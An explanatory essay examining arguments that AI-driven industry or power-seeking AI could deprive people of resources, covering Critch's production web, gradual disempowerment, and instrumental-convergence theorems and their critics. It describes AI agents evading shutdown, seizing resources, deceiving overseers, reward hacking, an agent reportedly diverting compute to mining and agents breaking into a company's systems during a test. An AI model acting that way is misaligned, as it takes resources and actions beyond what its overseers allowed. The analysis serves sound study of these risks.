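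Chance can decide the result. In two simulations with identical settings, people needed at least 32% of AI activity to be helpful. In one run, five early failures slowed the AI population, which gave the human population time to grow and offer more repairs, and both then flourished. The other run had only one early failure, and the human population shrank towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 such runs, the helpful share rose above the required level within ten human generations. The danger is smaller if AI systems can't repair themselves at all, because a shrinking human population then makes repairs scarcer. The AI population collapses after the next failures, and people can recover.

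Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity harms people, without specifying how. All their results about human decline depend on this assumption, though their results about which behaviour selection favours do not. If the harm in their equation were zero, the human population would grow no matter how many AI systems there were. The model can therefore show how harm might build up, but it isn't evidence that growing machine industry is harmful. Competition for energy or land is one possible source of harm, and evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

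### What happened to horses

The number of horses in the United States fell steeply after motor vehicles arrived. In the 2019 presentation *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek compares human workers with farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then eliminated. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but this did not save them. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees people enough jobs or a high enough wage.

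Smith points out that calories became cheaper as engines replaced horses, so engines did not outbid horses for food. Land for stables in cities and the human time needed to look after horses grew scarce, and both were worth more in other uses. A horse's work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it. The comparison therefore supports the prediction that wages will fall better than the prediction that food and energy will become too expensive.

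Horses depended entirely on the value of their work to people. They couldn't own the city land that was becoming more valuable, and their owners decided how many of them to breed. People own nearly all the world's land and power plants, and they have children without an employer's permission. A person with no assets and no work that anyone will pay for is closer to the horse's position, but she may still have a vote, a family and a legal claim to public support, protections that horses lacked.

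### The memory-chip shortage

Data centres already compete with ordinary buyers for memory chips. The fast memory that AI chips need is still scarce, and the companies that make it also make memory for phones and laptops, so factory capacity used for one can't be used for the other at the same time. An AI company can afford a high price because it expects to earn money from the memory, while a family replacing a laptop has no such income from it.

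This is the same kind of bidding as in the electricity example, but the consequences are much milder. Most people can wait another year to replace an old phone, but they can't wait that long for food. AI companies also sell their services to the public, so households get some use from the memory they were outbid for, whereas they would get none in Korinek's machine-only economy.

The supply of memory is also easier to expand than the supply of land. Manufacturers can build more factories, so a shortage need not be permanent, although building them takes years. In Song's model, owners of computing power can keep charging a high price if output runs into a hard limit. But if better technology keeps increasing what the same equipment can do, the extra income from owning it can almost vanish, even if nobody builds more.

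The shortage may protect people for now, because it limits AI without limiting human workers. Smith's argument depends on this kind of bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million advanced AI agents at once, while the world has more than three billion workers. But the same memory could run billions of agents that use efficient open models, so better software could loosen the limit before anyone opens another factory. Companies would then need more electricity only if they could find the chips and customers to use it.

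## The case that industry could stop serving people without anyone intending it

Companies often automate work because their rivals do, even if their managers would rather not. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this pressure could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people. In his account, companies hand one function after another to machines, the machines trade more and more with each other, and industry uses up what people need before people can agree to stop it. This happens without any AI system seizing power, and hardly anyone wants people to die. The case rests on invented stories and historical analogies, so its strength depends on whether each step would follow from the last.

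### The production web

Critch set out the argument in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His main story begins with software that helps managers run a company. It analyses cash flows, messages and relations among staff, and soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly every company adopts the software.

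The most automated companies make deals fastest. Trade grows among materials, property, construction and utility companies, and factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these firms can get everything they need from one another, like the mine, robot factory and power company in Korinek's example. Critch calls this network a production web. The firms replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

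At first people benefit, because the firms sell them many goods at very low prices. Once the firms stop using human-run banks, regulators lose track of them. Antitrust law offers little help because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers, who are benefiting from the low prices. By the time everyone realises that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms' facilities, which are also too well defended to shut down. The firms no longer need to please people, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

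Critch varies the details of the story to show that they hardly affect the outcome. Engineers can lose their jobs before managers do, and banks can automate instead of being left behind. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence.

Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who is in front. Similarly, correcting one company or one AI system might achieve little, because another would take its place. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve individual AI systems.

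The early steps are believable, since companies do copy cheaper methods and countries do compete for investment. The last steps are much weaker. The essay doesn't explain how industry would use up the oxygen, or how large it would have to grow first. Competition also normally rewards companies for serving customers and owners, so the firms need some other reason to keep expanding. In Critch's story, the reason is that training has given them opaque objectives that only roughly amount to maximising production. The AI is therefore already somewhat misaligned, even though it never plots a takeover.

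### Industries that need living customers

In 2024 Critch called the stage at which the economy stops depending on people "industrial dehumanization". He estimated about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He estimated another 50% chance of a slower extinction, in which people keep control at first but gradually cede the economy to machines, and the last people die between 2040 and 2050. These figures are his personal judgements. The 50% also includes deaths from armed conflict, so only part of it concerns pollution and the loss of resources.

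In a later argument, he divides industries by the customers they need. Hospitals, schools, farms and entertainment companies would have almost nobody to sell to if people disappeared, so their owners have a financial reason to want people alive. This would be true even if AI did all the work, because a hospital run by AI would still need patients. A mine or a power company, by contrast, could sell to machines. This difference matters little while people are the main buyers. If machines became the main buyers, money and political influence would flow to industries that could survive without people.

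Critch wants people to defend themselves as a special interest group, much as an industry does when it lobbies regulators. Entrepreneurs would use AI to build businesses in healthcare, farming and education, so that these industries gain enough from the AI boom to keep their influence. Countries would also agree to give such industries permanent priority. Critch co-founded a healthcare company, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal, though the proposal is also why he chose that business.

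American farming gives the proposal some support, since farmers have kept their subsidies for decades while producing only about 1% of the country's output. But farmers can vote, and other voters want food. A human lobby would be weaker if most wealth belonged to machines or to a few of their owners.

An industry that needs living customers doesn't necessarily need them to be healthy. A hospital, for example, earns money from treating people whose asthma gets worse near a gas turbine. But it also needs patients who can pay, directly or through insurance or taxes, so strengthening healthcare would protect people only if they still had an income or public support.

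Critch's later account also weakens the claim that nobody intends the result. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate machines replacing humanity, and he has met AI developers who think humanity should be replaced. If such people directed investment towards replacing humanity, extinction would be partly intended, not just a side effect.

### Farmland under solar panels

Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman describe an unintentional extinction in more detail in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In their story, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Many people come to see their robots as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights, and later let them vote and hold office.

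In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost all paid work. They also become the main buyers of goods and a majority of voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines rises in some places. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power, and most of them starve within a few years.

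The story depends most on people losing their incomes. A food shortage normally raises prices until farming is profitable again, but not if hungry people have no money. The machines would also have to need so much electricity that covering most of the world's farmland would be worthwhile, and the story includes no figure for how much that would be.

The loss of political power is just as important. A government that answered to hungry voters could ban solar panels on farmland or buy food for the poor. In the story, the government does neither, because robots now outnumber people and people chose to give them the vote, though robots could be useful without it.

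The robots' behaviour is also hard to explain. At first they are good companions and pledge to give their earnings to charity, yet a few years later they let nearly everyone starve. Feeding people would presumably be an obvious use for that money. Critch and Tsimerman don't explain what made the robots indifferent.

The machines in this supposedly unintentional extinction also kill people on purpose. When some protesters turn violent to regain control, the robots have them "killed off as pests". This killing is strategic because it removes people who are resisting. Critch and Tsimerman classify an extinction as intentional if it results from an intent to kill even some people. They could reply that most people in the story starve and that the killings didn't cause the famine, but the killings help defeat the people who might have ended it. A purely unintentional version would need machines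 that can keep farmland from hungry people without deadly force.

### Why states and markets might stop protecting people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require robots to vote. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need people both to make things and to buy them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI took over the work, most people would lose the wages that give them influence as customers.

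Markets could then stop supplying some necessities. Suppose a water company has fixed costs of $50 million a year and 10 million customers, who each pay $5 towards them. If 6 million customers can no longer pay, the other 4 million must each pay $12.50. Some of them then leave too, and the company may close even though a few people could still afford its water. Kulveit and colleagues expect higher prices for resource-intensive goods to be the first sign. Entertainment might become cheaper at the same time, so the economy could seem to be doing well.

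States also need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate the public and share power with it. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for security would need much less cooperation from its citizens. It could still hold elections while paying less attention to what voters needed.

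Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because their governments rely less on taxing citizens and can use the oil money to keep powerful groups loyal. But Norway has remained a democracy with generous public services since it became rich from oil. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a state's income no longer depends mainly on its citizens' work. However, Norway still needs people to run its offices and armed forces, so the comparison can't show what would happen if machines did that work too.

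The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state at a time when it no longer needed them. This danger is real, but it depends on how governments pay the income. A payment that officials could stop at will would give them power over everyone who received it. Shares that people owned outright would be safer, as long as courts still enforced property rights.

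### The argument that growth is the wrong aim

Some ecological economists think the problem starts with an economy that pursues endless growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't expect AI built in such an economy to serve human wellbeing. A very capable AI might learn to pursue growth too, and treat people as resources for its own expansion.

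People have already done something similar to other species. People and their livestock make up 95% of the total mass of mammals, according to Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*. Farmers who cleared forests mostly wanted land for crops or cattle, and the loss of wild animals was a side effect. This precedent shows that expansion can crowd out other species without hostility. It doesn't show that people would be equally helpless, because wild animals had no part in designing or owning the farms.

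O'Neill and colleagues want AI developers to replace maximising with *satisficing*, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They would use the Doughnut, a framework whose inner ring represents people's basic needs and whose outer ring represents nine environmental limits. Humanity already exceeds seven of these limits, while billions of people still lack essentials.

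They also propose caps on the energy and materials that data centres or whole economies may use. In the earlier example of the rebound effect, a tenfold gain in efficiency led to 50% more electricity use. A cap at the original level would have prevented that increase, however cheap AI became.

The claim that AI would inherit the economy's goal is weaker than the case for caps. Developers train language models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise national output. Seeking profit affects what a company builds and how quickly, but it doesn't show that the company's AI will pursue growth. Abandoning private profit might not be enough to prevent harm. Soviet planners drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, though post-growth economists could reply that those planners were pursuing growth too.

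Caps work regardless of a company's or an AI system's goals, as long as someone can enforce them. But they don't solve Critch's problem of competition between countries, because a country with a strict cap may lose data centres to one without. If that happens, a cap on local water use can still protect a town, but one country's cap on emissions can't protect the climate.

### Whether a faster disaster would come first

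Machines that could run every mine, factory and power plant could probably also design weapons and fight wars. People who lost control of such machines might die long before industry used up the farmland. If people kept control, it is unclear why they would let the machines starve them. Slow starvation therefore seems to require AI that obeys its owners enough not to seize power but too little to protect them.

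Critch largely accepts this objection for the next decade, when he expects any extinction to come from a sudden loss of control. He thinks the slower process could take until 2050 and might become impossible to stop well before the last people died. Given the objection, industry's side effects are less likely to be what finally kills people, but a slow decline could still do serious harm. People could lose clean water or political power even if no sudden disaster ever came.

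### Whether owners and voters would stop it

Shareholders would presumably notice if companies they owned were destroying their food supply. An AI manager that served them well would warn them and suggest an agreement with rival companies. Critch replies that boards would let AI managers act with fewer and fewer checks, because each check slows the company down. Every board might wish the others would stop removing checks, but none would want to stop first.

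This explains how boards could lose track of their companies, but not why an AI manager would fail to warn them of a danger to their lives. A manager that keeps the board satisfied while leading it to disaster is misaligned in the ordinary sense. Better methods of making AI follow its owners' real wishes would therefore prevent much of what Critch describes, even if companies competed just as hard.

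Competition would also be slow to eliminate considerate owners. Suppose two people own equal amounts of machine industry and earn the same return. One reinvests 99% of her income, while the other reinvests 95% and spends much of the rest on feeding people. By the time her fortune has grown 10,000-fold, his has grown about 6,900-fold, so he has fallen behind but is still vastly richer than before. Critch answers that owners who want to keep their influence may copy the most ruthless companies or invest in them, which would spread those companies' methods faster than differences in saving could.

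People without shares could resist in other ways. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines that threatened their livelihoods, and two decades later farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

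These examples show that people would probably resist, but not that they would win. As he concedes, the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and full automation would remove that need. Protest would therefore be most effective early, while companies still needed human labour and governments still relied on human soldiers. A country could use that time to protect farmland and guarantee people an income.

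### Whether AI could help people cooperate

AI that people could control might make it easier to agree on such protections. It could track pollution, warn governments about future shortages and help them design a treaty that each side could verify. A few countries control most of the world's chips and computing power, so an agreement would not need every company to volunteer. Those countries have avoided nuclear war for decades, partly because their leaders would probably die in one too.

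Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Tobacco companies did this for decades. AI could help a company lobby against a rule as easily as it could help a ministry write one. But many governments eventually taxed tobacco heavily and restricted its advertising, even though the companies were still rich.

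A gradual loss of farmland or clean water would resemble climate change more than nuclear war, at least at first. The harm would build up slowly and fall mainly on poor people, while the countries that acted first would bear the burden. Leaders would have a stronger reason to cooperate once their own food supply was at risk. By then, people might depend on the machines so heavily that shutting them down would itself cause a famine. But if the machines still obeyed people, governments could order them to grow food again instead of shutting them down.

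## The case that capable AI would seek resources whatever its goal

Governments could order machines to grow food only if the machines still obeyed people. Many AI safety researchers expect that a very capable misaligned AI would not obey, and that it would take energy, land and materials for its own purposes. They predict this without knowing what those purposes would be, based on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, a nurse who wants a house and a gambler who wants one more night at the casino have different final goals, but both could use money.

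The argument that this would be disastrous for people has five steps:

1. People will build very capable AI systems that choose their actions by how well those actions serve a final goal.
2. Intelligence does not determine what an agent wants (the *orthogonality thesis*), so some of these systems may give human welfare little or no weight.
3. Extra energy, matter and computing power would help with almost any final goal.
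4. These systems will therefore try to acquire more of such resources.
5. They will try to acquire so much that people lose what they need to live, and at least one will succeed.

This argument rests mainly on reasoning and mathematical models, because nobody has built an AI with the abilities it assumes. Most critics accept that resources are useful but doubt that an AI would always find them worth pursuing, let alone take so much that people would die.

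### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

The argument took its modern form in the work of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he says he expects advanced AI systems of any design to have certain drives, including one to acquire resources, unless someone deliberately counteracts them. A later restatement, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. The robot would have a reason to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its play, and to rob banks, because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors. It would also have a reason to act quickly, because getting resources early would let it use them for longer and keep others from using them.

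In 2008 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why a capable AI could kill people out of indifference, without hating them: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one form of the disaster *infrastructure profusion*. An AI turns most of the matter within its reach into equipment that serves its goal, and humanity's future is lost as a side effect. In one of his examples, an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computers, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with an earlier version, in which the machine uses up only the Earth.

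Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training would leave a capable AI with many preferences that nobody chose. Even if most of these were easy to satisfy, the AI could keep using matter and energy to satisfy the others.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think we can predict that a capable AI will gather resources, even if we don't know its goal, couldn't follow its plans and can't predict how it will get them. They compare this to how a beginner can be confident that a strong chess program will win without being able to guess its next move.

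### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model. It divides the world into n regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. The actions available to it depend on the resources it sends there, and each action can use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it gives the final state s of each region a score and adds the scores up:

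U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever plan leads to the highest total.

Suppose people live in region h. The agent is indifferent to this region if the score U_h is the same whatever happens there. Even an indifferent agent may have reason to change things there, because the region may contain what the paper calls a *cheap lunch*, a course of action that returns at least as many resources as it uses. Solar panels are an example, because they return the energy it takes to build them and then keep producing more.

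Let u be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without any resources from h. Let b be a plan for those other regions that uses the resources from the cheap lunch, and suppose the agent can carry out both together. The theorem is then:

If U(b) > u, every optimal plan includes an action that gains resources from region h.

In the proof, region h adds the same amount to every plan's total, so that amount can't affect which plan scores highest. A plan that gains nothing from h scores at most u in the other regions. The agent can score more than u there by taking the cheap lunch and following b.

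A weaker result covers an agent that cares somewhat about the people's region. The agent will still take resources from that region if U(b) > u + Δ, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores it could give the region.

Suppose an AI in a desert scores one point for every proof it checks there. Its own power supply lets it check 100, and solar panels in an inhabited valley would let it check 130. If it is indifferent to the valley, it builds the panels, and would do so even for one extra proof. If the valley's condition can change its score by up to 20 points, it still builds them, because the 30 points it gains are more than the 20 it could lose. If the valley's condition can change its score by up to 40 points, we can't use the theorem to predict what the AI will do, and it may leave the valley alone.

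### What the theorem shows about people

The theorem proves less than the story of the Riemann hypothesis suggests. Any action that gains resources from the valley satisfies it, including buying surplus electricity from the people who live there. Waser argued in 2008 that instrumental convergence would tend to make intelligent machines behave ethically, because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade, but only while trade brought in more than force would. Serious harm therefore depends on the further assumption that the AI is powerful enough to gain more by rearranging the valley than by trading with its inhabitants.

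The paper includes a toy world in which this assumption holds. Each region is a row of bits, each set to 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the people's region reads 0101, a pattern they like, and the AI's own region reads 0000. An AI that cares only about its own region burns all four of the people's bits, leaving them with XXXX, and uses the energy to fill its region with 1s. An AI that values 1s equally in both regions burns three of the six 0s and turns the other three into 1s. It keeps the people's 1s but still destroys their pattern. So an AI that cares what happens to people's surroundings may still ruin those surroundings if it wants them arranged differently.

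The model leaves out much of what makes seizing resources difficult. Its agent knows the result of every plan and can compare them all without effort. Human defenders and rival machines are not represented as separate agents, and the agent can predict their responses. The regions are independent, whereas real pollution crosses borders. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits, and say the theorem may have little bearing on which plans a system with limited computing power would find.

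They still think the Earth would be worth taking. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or nearly 3 kilowatt-hours, and its plants and other organic matter hold about ten times as much energy. Tipler, another writer they discuss, expects AI to leave people alone because resources are abundant elsewhere, but an AI could use both the asteroids and the Earth. It would have a reason to stay away only if it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth, which depends partly on how much it would have to give up to spare people.

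### Whether useful resources are worth pursuing

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that even if something would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things and would probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to build a power plant.

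Some people reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent machine almost nothing. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply makes an assumption about the AI's desires, which the argument was supposed to do without.

He then calculates what an AI would choose if its desires were random. He assigns a random value to every complete way the world could turn out, without favouring any of them. In a single decision, the AI is then as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as seizing it.

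Some biases do appear when the AI has more than two options or makes a series of decisions. It leans towards actions that leave less to chance, stop its desires from changing, and give it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the bias against changing desires, arguing that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals.

If the random values follow a bell curve, the preference for certainty depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that an action gives to different outcomes:

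‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

This number is 1 if the result is certain, 0.71 if two results are equally likely, and 0.5 if four are. An option with a more certain result is more likely to be either the best or the worst on the list. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the AI would choose the most favoured of three actions 38% of the time and the least favoured 29% of the time. Seizing resources can also leave more to chance than staying put, and the bias then makes the AI less likely to seize them.

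However, random desires are a poor model of the AI that companies are likely to build. An agent with such desires could care as much about where one leaf falls as about anything a customer would pay for. Companies train systems to write software, find drugs or make money, and computing power and energy help with all of these. Gallow sets this issue aside, although he thinks it is fair to suspect that an AI would be more likely to want what its developers trained it to do. His results are strong evidence that rationality alone doesn't lead an agent to seek resources, but commercial training still might.

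### When an agent would choose more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion by treating resources as one form of power. He compares the situations an agent could put itself in by looking at the plans each situation allows. Under each plan, every possible outcome has some probability. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it allows all the same combinations of probabilities plus others.

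An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. When a resource such as electricity improves the agent's chances of success whatever its goal, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Real choices usually require an agent to give something up, and what it does may then depend on how hard its goal is to satisfy. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 50%, leaving about 17% for each of the others.

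If the agent is happy with three of the outcomes, it will rule out the fourth, which guarantees it an outcome it wants. If it is happy with only one, it will raise the chance of that one to 50%, since ruling out a bad outcome would give it only a 33% chance of success. No single ranking of the two options by power could predict both choices. Tarsney proves more generally that, without some information about an agent's goals, nobody can rank all its options by power in a way that predicts what it will do.

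He thinks the prediction works best for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Most agents in that position would be tempted to seek such power, unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a lot by trying. An AI among many rivals of similar strength would face the same risks as an ambitious person does today, and instrumental convergence would be little help in predicting its behaviour. The danger therefore depends heavily on how far ahead of people and other machines one AI could get.

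One agent can have power without taking it from another. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, so each has complete control over the pizza at the same time. Energy and land are harder to share, since two agents can't burn the same gas or use the same field for both wheat and solar panels.

### From some resources to everything people need

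Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an AI catastrophe depends on the claim that many AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. This is a much stronger claim than that they would seek some resources, as someone who works for a salary does without threatening humanity. Thorstad says he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way.

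Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

In the desert example, Δ measures the most that the valley's condition could matter to the AI. If Δ is modest, the AI might leave the valley alone when it has little to gain from using it, but not when it has a lot to gain. Thorstad calls this danger *rapid swamping*, in which an AI values some other achievement so highly that it outweighs the loss of human control. He accepts that training will produce some unwanted goals and that developers may not notice them, but he thinks nobody has shown that the errors will be anywhere near large enough to cause rapid swamping.

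Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether huge amounts of resources help with almost any goal. He points out that an action helps only in comparison with some alternative. Suppose an applicant would get a job by writing to either the dean or the head of department, but not by writing to the college president. Writing to the dean helps her compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the head of department. Similarly, gathering enormous amounts of energy might help an AI compared with doing nothing, but not compared with working on its task.

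Sharadin adds that even if AI systems had reasons to seek extreme amounts of resources, those reasons would probably be very weak. But weak reasons might still be enough to make an AI seek them. The AI in the desert would cover the valley with panels for one extra proof if it was indifferent to the valley, or if the valley's condition could change its score by less than one point.

Another argument is based on counting the possible goals an AI could have. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards in their model, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. In a simplified case, an agent can settle permanently in one of three states, one of which is being off. If each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward, the agent avoids shutdown two times out of three. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents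 would also gather resources at others' expense.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also poses a problem he calls Dreamland, which replaces the off state with, say, ten connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. The agent then has twelve states available, and the same counting method predicts that ten out of twelve agents will choose to count sheep forever. If a sensible AI would see that these ten states hardly differ, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

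The number of bad goals an AI could have is also a poor guide to how likely it is to have one. Thorstad could commit many crimes against an old woman who needs help crossing the street, and could help her in only a few ways, but his upbringing and capacity to learn made him likely to turn out helpful. He expects a superintelligent AI to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst goals.

But an AI could understand morality without caring about it, just as a con man may know what his victims would consider fair. Thorstad's argument counts against the idea that an AI's goals are drawn at random, but it depends on training shaping what an AI pursues as well as what it knows. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear how hard it will be to shape what an AI pursues. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be more than enough to worry us.

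### Goals that are small, local or cheap to satisfy

Bostrom warns that limiting an AI's goal may not limit its use of resources, so giving AI systems only small tasks that take little energy, such as delivering a quart of milk, may not be a reliable safeguard. Suppose an AI's only goal is to have made a million paperclips, and it is 99.9% sure that it has. Better sensors and another count would make it 99.99% sure. With no other goal to weigh against that small gain, the AI has a reason to use more energy, and it could always find another check to run.

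A small penalty for using resources can stop this. If the AI values success at 1 and subtracts 0.001 for each unit of energy it uses, a recount that takes one unit gains 0.0009 and loses 0.001, so the AI stops. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* similarly states that the goal of using as few resources as possible would limit an AI's growth. But resource use is hard to measure correctly, since an AI penalized only for its own electricity could hand the recount to another machine.

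Developers could also build AI that satisfices, meaning that it settles for a plan that is good enough, as O'Neill and colleagues recommend in place of maximising. Such an AI might accept any plan with a 99% chance of success and have no reason to seek the last 1%. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, powerful AI to do the job would also be good enough. A satisficing AI might never choose that plan, but its goal wouldn't rule it out.

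A local goal, such as keeping one greenhouse warm, limits what the AI wants to change but not where it gets its fuel. In the toy world, the AI that stripped the people's region of resources cared only about its own region. Local goals are safest when they need few resources or when bringing in more from far away is too hard. A deadline also helps, because an AI that must finish by Friday has no use for a power plant that takes two years to build.

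These safeguards work better for an AI that fetches milk than for one that runs a company. Owners who want the highest possible profit year after year may not accept an AI that stops at an adequate profit. The risk is therefore greatest for the open-ended goals that people may have the strongest commercial reasons to assign.

### What AI systems have done so far

An AI system's behavior counts as evidence for the argument only if it is resource-seeking, meaning that the system acquires something widely useful because it would help with later aims. Many systems instead break rules to finish a task or improve their score, which is better described as task-seeking.

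Thorstad discusses several older experiments with simple agents. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of dry-looking tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them, and stopped watering. This was a form of task-seeking, because the agent pursued its score and acquired nothing.

Another agent learned to open chests with keys. In a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, because it had come to treat keys as a goal in themselves rather than as a means of opening chests. The result suggests that an AI might also come to pursue money or computing power for its own sake if it always accompanied success during training.

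Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. Its answer shows neither kind of seeking, but it is weak evidence that a more capable AI would be safe, because the model was describing an imaginary choice and gave up nothing by refusing.

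The reported case closest to resource-seeking involves ROME, an agent developed at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. During training, it reportedly diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining. Computing power and money are useful for almost any goal, so the chess robot would want them too. The case shows an agent taking a resource that people had set aside for something else. But the agent could have stumbled on mining while trying out actions, without any plan for the proceeds. To call this resource-seeking in the full sense, we would need evidence that it mined because the money would help it later.

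In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. The incident gives the broader argument some support, because Tarsney counts information among the things that are useful for almost any goal, and the agents broke into someone else's computers to get it. But they sought it for the test they were taking, so the incident is poor evidence that they would stockpile energy or money for the future.

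A better experiment would give an agent a task it could finish with the resources it already had, then offer it extra computing power in exchange for a small penalty. Researchers could tell some copies that more tasks were coming and others that this was the last one. If only the copies that expected more work accepted the penalty, that would be good evidence of resource-seeking. If both groups accepted it, the agent might just have learned to collect computing power, as the other agent had learned to collect keys.

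## How much growth a habitable Earth could bear

If an AI kept gathering energy for its own purposes, or if rival companies kept building, the heat from their machines would eventually warm the whole planet. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2025 on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast. Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes him as saying that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". The scenario is speculative, because nobody has built a commercial fusion plant or an industry that grows without people. But the physics is old and simple, so the growth required can be calculated.

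### How the Earth sheds heat

Averaged over day and night and over the whole globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Earth. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect roughly 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the other 238 watts. It can get rid of this heat only by radiating infrared light into space. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = σT⁴

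P is in watts per square metre, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth loses as much heat as it absorbs at its *emission temperature*, which is 255 K, or −18 °C. A surface at that temperature radiates about 240 watts per square metre. The ground is warmer, about 288 K on average, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat that rises from it, and most of the radiation that reaches space comes from colder air higher up.

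A power plant that burns coal, splits uranium or fuses hydrogen releases energy stored in its fuel. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate on top of the 238 watts and can do so only by getting warmer.

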